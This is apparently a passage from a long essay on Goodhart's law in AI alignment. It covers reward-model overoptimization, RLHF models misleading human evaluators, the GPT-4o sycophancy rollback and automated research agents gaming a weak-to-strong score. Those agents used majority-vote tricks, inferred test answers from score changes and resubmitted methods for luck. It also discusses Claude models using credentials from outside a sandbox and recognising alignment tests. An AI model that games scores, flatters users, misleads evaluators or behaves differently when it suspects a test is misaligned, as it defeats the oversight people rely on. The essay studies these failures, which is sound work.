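reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The original model's average score is 0. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They caution that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

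If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score is d(1 − 0.1d), which peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. The table compares two hypothetical proxies, this one and a worse one with β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score, β = 0.1 | Gold score, β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
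| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.66 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 | −1.25 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 | −15 |

With the better proxy, the peak is at about 200 billion answers to one prompt, far more than any developer using best-of-n will generate. With the worse proxy, the peak is at about 150 answers, and generating 60,000 loses a third of the gain. The last two rows go far beyond what the experiment tested, so they show only what the formula implies.

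The peak in the gold score can't be detected from the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d in the experiments while the gold score levelled off and fell. A trigger that halted training when the proxy score dropped would therefore not have stopped training during the decline. A limit on d would have worked better, but only if the developer already knew where the peak was. The limit would also have to differ between methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues also note that a small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour a great deal while barely increasing d.

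Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores, and so did more labels, once there were more than about 2,000. Training a proxy four times on the same labels did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many labels improved it substantially. The KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. These results came from one experimental environment and one family of models, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It adds that the decline can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

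The gold model's preferences are correct by design, so its judgments don't contain the errors that a tired or deceived human rater would make. The experiment therefore measures only how badly a reward model mispredicts its raters' preferences when answers are optimized against it. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out cases where raters choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

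### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how accurately people judged a model's work before and after RLHF, on tasks with known correct answers. In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which they could check by running their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

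The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments in the same kind of task, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

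| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

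Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the result there. In the first setting, evaluators caught 59% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 35% afterwards.

Evaluators seem to have tried just as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the questions for both versions of the model, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The errors had become harder to find. Before RLHF, the model would sometimes start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, or invent evidence that made no sense. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence included plausible statistics. Its wrong programs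 had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but would typically have failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

An approval rate would have made the trained models look safer in all three settings, so a trigger that slowed deployment when approval fell would not have activated. Wen and colleagues point out that developers can't rely on spot checks either, because developers can also misjudge the models' outputs.

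### The faults in the training setup

A later attempt to build on this experiment found serious problems with it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reran the training with the original code for the questions and the general reward model. As before, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, but their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

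The cause was in the code, which gave the language model only the first few hundred tokens of each story and gave the reward model only the question, the two answers and the argument. An AI model compared the full and shortened stories and estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. So the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

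Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, which required a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they cut the story again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the missing text from that of the older model or the prompts. They didn't rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming task, although they found that the code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

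In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team replies that it made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text, and that popular training software often cuts texts short. The team still calls the misleading behaviour unintended. The reply is only partly convincing, because a hurried judge can at least look something up in the story, as the study's evaluators could, and the original paper never mentioned the cuts.

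The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces models like these, but the finding that people approved far more wrong answers from these particular models still holds. If anything, the faults make the approval figures more worrying as a safety measure. Approval of the question-answering model rose by 9.4 points even though the model had rarely seen enough of the story to answer, and neither the evaluators' verdicts nor the experimenters' own checks revealed this.

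Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in a commercial product, though with feedback from users instead of paid raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. In this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

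OpenAI ran its usual tests before release. Offline evaluations, which use fixed prompts, generally looked good, as did A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new model and OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, but had no pre-release test for it. It weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to launch.

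The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

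OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs signal probably increased it further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure, though it still reflects what users like.

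The A/B tests were a poor check on this change because they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had taught the model to please people even when that meant giving worse advice, a test that counted the same ratings would have scored that as an improvement. An automatic rule that blocked any update with lower user approval than its predecessor would not have blocked this one.

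A rule that blocked any launch when an expert tester felt uneasy would have stopped this one. But OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so the rule's false alarm rate is unknown. It may well be high, since testers who spend days with a new model will usually find something odd about it.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop a release. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned a trial phase for volunteers. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this failure, while giving more weight to testers' impressions might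 catch a different one.

### When optimization harms and when it stops helping

Training on an imperfect measure can do damage, as in these cases, or it can stop achieving anything. Which happens depends heavily on how large the measure's rare errors are.

Suppose that the true quality of an answer is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers correctly. It gives the other one a bonus of between 10 and 1,000 points for some irrelevant reason, such as an odd phrase. Choosing the highest-scoring of 50 answers gives an average quality of about 0.96, because there is rarely a bonus among them. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a bonus and is chosen regardless of its quality, so the average falls to 0.68. With 10,000, it is 0.50, the same as for an answer picked at random. A test on 100 ordinary answers would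 most likely have found no errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse this mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the target and ξ is an error independent of G, and ask how keeping only the cases with the highest M affects G.

If the target and the error are both normally distributed, the target keeps improving. The correlation between M and G among the top cases fades extremely slowly.

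If the target has a maximum and the error follows an exponential distribution, the target improves with the score until it reaches a plateau. Once an exponential error passes a given level, it exceeds that level by the same amount on average, however high the level is. Beyond a certain point, then, a higher score is no longer evidence of a better result on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law because further optimization is useless but harmless.

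If the error follows a power law, under which huge values are rare but not extremely rare, the target first rises as selection gets stronger and then falls back to its unselected average. This has been called a strong Goodhart's law. When a power-law error passes a given level, it exceeds that level by an average amount proportional to the level. A bad answer needs a bigger error than a good one to reach a high score, so a bad answer that reaches one tends to overshoot by more. Among the very top scores, higher scores therefore go with worse answers.

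With thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more narrowly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of cases, where ρ is the ordinary correlation between measure and target. That limit is the top 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, the measure remains informative down to roughly the top exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is 1/ρ² − 1. At a correlation of 0.99, that is about one case in 50 billion. So a developer who knows only that a reward model correlates at 0.99 with careful human judgement can't tell whether to stop at the best of 7 answers or the best of 50 billion.

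They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure underestimated this effect, but across 100,000 versions of the system it had a correlation of 0.8 with the true target. The version with the highest measured score got 986 on the true target, while the best version got 56,539. The simulation is very simple and they don't present it as strong evidence, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with the target and still lead a developer to pick a version far worse than the best one.

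The formal results above all assume that the error is unrelated to the target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and defines the outcomes by how the expected target, E[G | M > m], changes as the threshold m rises.

| Form | As selection on the measure becomes extreme |
| --- | --- |
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays correlated with the target, which approaches its maximum |
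| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the target still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The target stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The target approaches its minimum |

The labels differ slightly from those in the 2024 paper. A target's fall back to its average counted as "strong" there, because over-optimizing did harm, but counts as "weak" here, because the target doesn't fall to its minimum. What a "weak" effect means therefore depends on which definition the writer used.

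For normal distributions, dependence between target and error doesn't change the outcome, which stays benign as long as the target varies more than the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the error is thick-tailed and tends to be large when the target is low. The expected target then shrinks in proportion to (1/m)^(b−1), where m is the threshold and a larger b means a thinner tail. Surprisingly, the expected target in this case shrinks faster when the tail is thinner. Raising the threshold from 10 to 100 cuts it to a hundredth of its earlier value with b = 3, and to a thousandth with b = 4.

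This case is artificial, but flattery may resemble it. Honest and flattering models give much the same answer to a user with a sensible plan, but a user with a terrible plan may reward praise with a thumbs-up and the truth with a thumbs-down, which would inflate ratings most where the advice is worst. If so, training harder for thumbs-up ratings would do more harm than the results for independent errors suggest. Nobody has published the distribution of errors in human approval, and its tail would be difficult to measure because it consists of rare cases in which people are confident and badly wrong.

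### Stopping early and collecting fresh ratings

Developers can reasonably reply that optimization in the 2022 experiment improved results before making them worse, so a developer can stop early. Ratings also stay useful for longer if people keep supplying new ones.

How far a developer can go depends on the number of ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show why in a simplified mathematical model where the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, people have looked at no more than 2M answers. Training has no information about the rest, so it can do no better than find the best of the answers that people compared. Because the largest of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number, the gain over the original model is at most

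σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If every answer were relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, an improvement of 37% for 500 times as many ratings.

The formula also suggests a limit for a trigger, since K should grow about as fast as log(pM). Each doubling of the ratings then allows another 0.69 nats, or roughly twice as many answers to choose from in best-of-n selection. If a team doubles its optimization without collecting more ratings, it gets closer to the point where the proxy becomes misleading.

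Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the best achievable gold score followed the square root of log M almost perfectly (R² = 0.992). Plain log M fit nearly as well (0.990), so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The pattern held fairly well even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But the researchers found the best stopping point for each proxy using the gold score, which a company training on human ratings doesn't have.

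Fresh ratings help because the reward model learns from the kinds of answer the language model now gives. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. Under that assumption, splitting a distance d into k rounds of reinforcement learning, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the gold score. With β = 0.5 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 3.5.

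Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with small models, using a gold model as the rater. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Keeping all earlier ratings worked better than using only the newest. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained whatever they tried.

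They also compared ways of starting each round and found that going back to the original model every time was the most reliable. When they continued from the latest version instead, a model that had overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. A trigger that pauses training after the damage is done should therefore make developers return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, instead of letting them continue with new ratings.

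But the rater in these experiments was a gold model, whose ratings are correct by definition. Fresh ratings help when a reward model no longer predicts what its raters would approve. If the raters themselves approve 65% of wrong answers, as in one of Wen's settings, new ratings will train the reward model to score those answers highly too. It will then match its raters more closely without making the answers any more correct.

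Finding that out takes a different kind of judgement. The correct answers in Wen's study came from several readers with no time limit and, for the programs, from an average of 34 tests per problem. A company couldn't afford that for every answer, but it could recheck a random sample of approved answers, as with the agents' research tasks, as long as it never trained on the sample.

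## AI agents set to raise an alignment research score

Rechecking approved answers works only if somebody can tell which ones are correct. Once an AI is much better than people at a task, such as writing a million lines of complicated code, even careful reviewers with plenty of time might be unable to judge its work. An AI trained on their feedback could learn to repeat their mistakes. But it may already know how to do the task, in which case reviewers only have to show it what people want. Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of getting a stronger model to use its full ability when only a weaker supervisor can train it.

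Unusually for alignment research, this problem has a single numerical score for progress. In 2026 Anthropic had a team of AI agents try to raise the score, and they came close to the maximum in five days.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, introduced the score in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. First they trained it on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new questions, making some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

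PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised a GPT-4 student on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. Reward models do this task, and of those tested it is the closest to how companies align their models.

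PGR is a relative measure. In the example above, the student still gets a quarter of the questions wrong, and the score would be the same whether those questions were trivial or the ones where mistakes do most harm. PGR is also noisier when the gap is small. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which equals 0.07 on the PGR scale if the gap is 20 points and 0.34 if it is 4 points.

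The main limitation of PGR is that it requires known answers, both to train the ceiling model and to grade the student. Nobody will have those answers for tasks that only a superhuman AI can do. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and used known answers for the sake of the experiment. A student trained for too long starts copying its supervisor's mistakes, and on the language tasks, using the correct answers to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 percentage points. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and don't count it as a valid method.

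They expected their setup to make the problem look easier than it will be, for two reasons. Future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's mistakes, because models learn from huge amounts of human writing. The students had also probably seen similar questions during their original training, whereas superhuman skills may be harder to bring out because no human text demonstrates them.

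### Nine agents and 800 hours

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings on a shared forum. It could submit a student's predictions to a server any number of times and get back the PGR. Each agent started with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

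The supervisor and the student were small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

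The comparison somewhat favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day would have worked 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. These advantages probably don't account for a fourfold difference, but a larger human team with the same freedom might have come closer.

Some of the agents' methods were real attempts to solve the intended problem. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong, based on the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's preference before training. It adjusts the doubtful labels, trains the student on the result, and repeats the process using the student's improved judgement.

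### From chat to production

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test that produced the 0.97 had effectively become part of their development process. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct, which the agents hadn't designed them to do. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods.

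According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. Its result on chat was therefore not mainly luck. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, which were much less reliable for code. Its high PGR on one task was a poor guide to its performance on others.

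The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the half-point improvement was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-adjusting method with a PGR of 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 apparently didn't get a production trial. The researchers suspect that they extracted the strong model's preferences too crudely for the method to work. The study tried only one method in production, once, so it doesn't show whether the agents' ideas are useful there.

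### Raising the score without the supervisor

Wen and colleagues had tried to make cheating difficult. They kept the correct answers out of the agents' workspaces and balanced the coding questions so that a program's difficulty did not indicate whether it was correct. The agents found other ways to raise the score, none of which the researchers had predicted.

| What agents did | Why the score rose | Would a fresh test expose it? |
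| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the most common answer to each maths problem | It was usually correct | No, if the new problems share the pattern |
| Grouped programs by the AI model that had written them | Some groups contained more correct programs | Only if the new programs come from different models |
| Ran programs against tests | The results showed which programs worked | No |
| Tried many random starting points and kept the best | Some did well on this test by luck | Yes |
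| Worked out some test answers from changes in the score | They could then submit those answers | Yes |

The last column follows from how each shortcut works. For the maths and coding shortcuts, it also agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that methods that exploited patterns in the data kept working on tests with different or harder problems. The agents' judgements on those problems were often correct, but they didn't come from training a strong model with a weak supervisor, so they didn't help with the problem that PGR is supposed to represent.

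Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, and recommends that people inspect the methods as well as the results. Anyone who reads a program that always chooses the most common answer can see that it ignores the supervisor, even if it scores well. Inspection was feasible because people could still understand the agents' ideas. Wen and colleagues don't expect that to last if developers reward only results. Patching the test environment led the agents to new shortcuts. Limiting submissions suppressed the shortcuts only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and kept using shortcuts.

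### Several benchmarks and a hidden one

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made the score harder to game. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, trained small models to reduce one of ten faults, such as deception or giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each fault, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score was the geometric mean, across those benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is only 20%, so neglecting one benchmark lowers the score sharply.

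The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. An AI monitor read the code before each run, and the researchers tested the results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. On that benchmark, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is fairly good evidence that several measures can help if they test the same fault in different ways, although Manheim and Garrabrant were right that adding metrics doesn't remove the problem.

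After the runs, another monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, and one of these reached the top three for its fault. The true share of cheating may be higher, because the monitor that read the code and the one that confirmed cheating both ran on the same model as the agents and could well have missed the same things.

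Luck also raises the scores of agents that follow the rules. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they report the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it was. An error of that size would matter little for deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. But the human researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

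In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri was an independent check in the main experiment, but here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself. The gap could therefore be larger than 7 points for behaviour that Petri doesn't cover.

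A smaller independent experiment shows how a combined score can hide a failure. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, had an OpenAI model retrain a version of Google's Gemma with its safety training removed. On unseen questions, the retrained model's combined "alignment score" rose from 45.5 to 93.3, above the official Gemma's 79.5. But it refused 7.2% of harmless requests, up from none, which broke the experiment's limit of five points. The test used only 116 harmless questions, so chance could explain why the result exceeded the limit. Still, a rule based only on the combined score would not have checked that limit.

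### Faster research or harder checking

The optimistic view is that a measurable goal lets alignment research speed up along with AI. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people should give AI agents every safety task with an easily checked numerical result and spend their own time deciding which numbers are worth raising. The post also calls for a large public benchmark on which AI companies would compete to build the best safety researcher. That might attract money and talent to the work, but it would also put the benchmark under the kind of pressure Campbell described.

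In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue against relying on such numbers. They give PGR as an example of a measure that people designed and agents now optimize. In their view, nobody can directly measure the alignment of a very capable AI, because that would mean observing it where it could do serious harm. Researchers must instead use proxies and judge how much the results mean, which people do unreliably. Optimization makes this worse because the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. If agents later design the measures too, a flaw in one measure will spread to all the research that relies on it.

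They also warn that a large volume of research can create false confidence. Suppose ten studies each find that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Agents that have the same training are especially likely to make the same assumptions.

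Both views fit the evidence so far. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with such ideas would have, so automation saved work even with human checking. But spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods in the later study would take one person 40 working weeks. Anthropic expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck.

Anthropic hopes to get around this by using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents on research tasks that are harder to grade. But those tasks have no answer key, so people can't use PGR to confirm that the training worked on them. They would have to infer it from success on tasks that have an answer key.

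### "Continue while the score rises"

Suppose a company lets work on more capable models continue as long as its best PGR keeps rising. Under that rule, the work could have continued while the score in the 2026 study rose from 0.23 to 0.97, even though the one production trial showed no clear benefit. On the maths task, choosing the most common answer would have counted as alignment progress.

The company could also satisfy the rule by chance. If agents have stopped improving and their scores vary only by luck, doubling the number of attempts gives a 50% chance of a new record, because the best attempt is as likely to be in the second half as in the first. An agent costs $22 an hour, so a company with a release at stake could easily afford more attempts.

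The rule fails in the opposite way near the top of the scale. A PGR of 0.97 leaves almost no room for improvement, so the rule would soon stop the company just when its research had apparently succeeded. The company would then have to choose a harder task on which the score could rise again, and it could choose one where quick gains were likely.

A stricter rule would let the company continue only if people had read the winning method and the method had improved the production model on a test that no agent had used. That rule would have stopped the company after the Sonnet 4 trial, which may have been unnecessary if a crude implementation caused the failure. The test would also need known answers, so the company couldn't apply the rule to tasks on which the model outperforms every available expert.

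## Alignment tests that models recognise as tests

AI companies also test how a finished model behaves by placing it in many invented situations and reporting the share in which it does something forbidden. For example, a test might give the model a job inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, where it can reach a password it has no permission to use.

Anthropic's broadest test of this kind is an automated behavioural audit. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the audit ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. It gave the model working computer tools. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks.

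The count is a proxy for how the model will behave in use. It can inform a release decision only if the model would behave the same way in the same situation outside a test. Seeded tests of human reviewers have the same problem, because reviewers may realise that somebody planted an error.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may voice it in its answer or reasoning, or it may show only in the model's internal activity. A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, which cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude, which allow the model to say it suspects a test but advise it to act as if the consequences may be real.

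### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. One test used a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5, released in June. The model also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, and published the result with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

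The fall from 39% to 3.1% could be due to better training, or to better recognition of tests if Mythos 5.2 behaves well mainly when it suspects one. The sandbox figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Suppose that a model recognises 96% of tests, and that it behaves badly in 1% of the tests it recognises and 20% of those it doesn't. The test then reports

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% = 1.76%,

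or about 1.8%. In real use, if the model never suspects a test, the rate is 20%, more than eleven times as high. An earlier model with the same two habits that recognised only 30% of tests would have scored 14.3%. A company that refused to release any model scoring above 5% would have blocked the earlier model and released the later one, although both behave equally badly in use.

The developer could look only at the tests that the model didn't recognise. Of 1,000 scenarios, that would leave 40, with bad conduct in about eight. That is enough to show a problem, though the 95% interval for the rate of bad conduct would run from roughly 10% to 35%. But the developer would have to know which 40 the model hadn't recognised, and those may also be the scenarios that tempt it least.

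### How much recognition could hide

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the rate of bad conduct without recognition. If R is the reported rate and q is the share of tests in which recognition changed what the model did, the limit is R / (1 − q). This is the worst case, in which the model behaved perfectly in all of those tests and every instance of bad conduct came from the rest.

| Model | Assumed q | Reported rate | Highest possible rate without recognition |
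| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 96% | 3.1% | 78% |

In Anthropic's behavioural audit, as cheema describes it, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped "a substantive choice". Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%. AISI's 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which is a much weaker condition.

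None of these shares was measured on the sandbox test itself, so the table can't show how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 is real. If the audit's figures carry over, most of it is. Opus 5.5 offers some further support, since it scored about as well with less sign of recognising tests. At the other extreme, a model could take what it shouldn't in three-quarters of real cases and still score 3.1%. That seems unlikely, because it would have to change its conduct every time it considered that something might be a test. But the tools for reading internal activity can miss signs of recognition, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

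The 43% also does not indicate the direction of the effect. It would include both a model that left a password alone because it suspected a trap and one that took it because it thought nothing in a test was real. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Other models have also combined better scores with more recognition of tests. Mythos Preview improved on essentially all of the audit's safety measures, while its evaluation awareness was about 30% higher than that of Opus 4.6. *Overview*, from the same set of summaries, reports that in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considered whether it was in a test. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 improved on most alignment measures and voiced recognition of tests significantly more often than earlier models. More capable models may be better at both following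 their training and spotting tests, so scores and recognition could rise together without one causing the other. Testing whether recognition affects scores requires an experiment that varies recognition while keeping everything else the same.

### Telling the model that it is in a test

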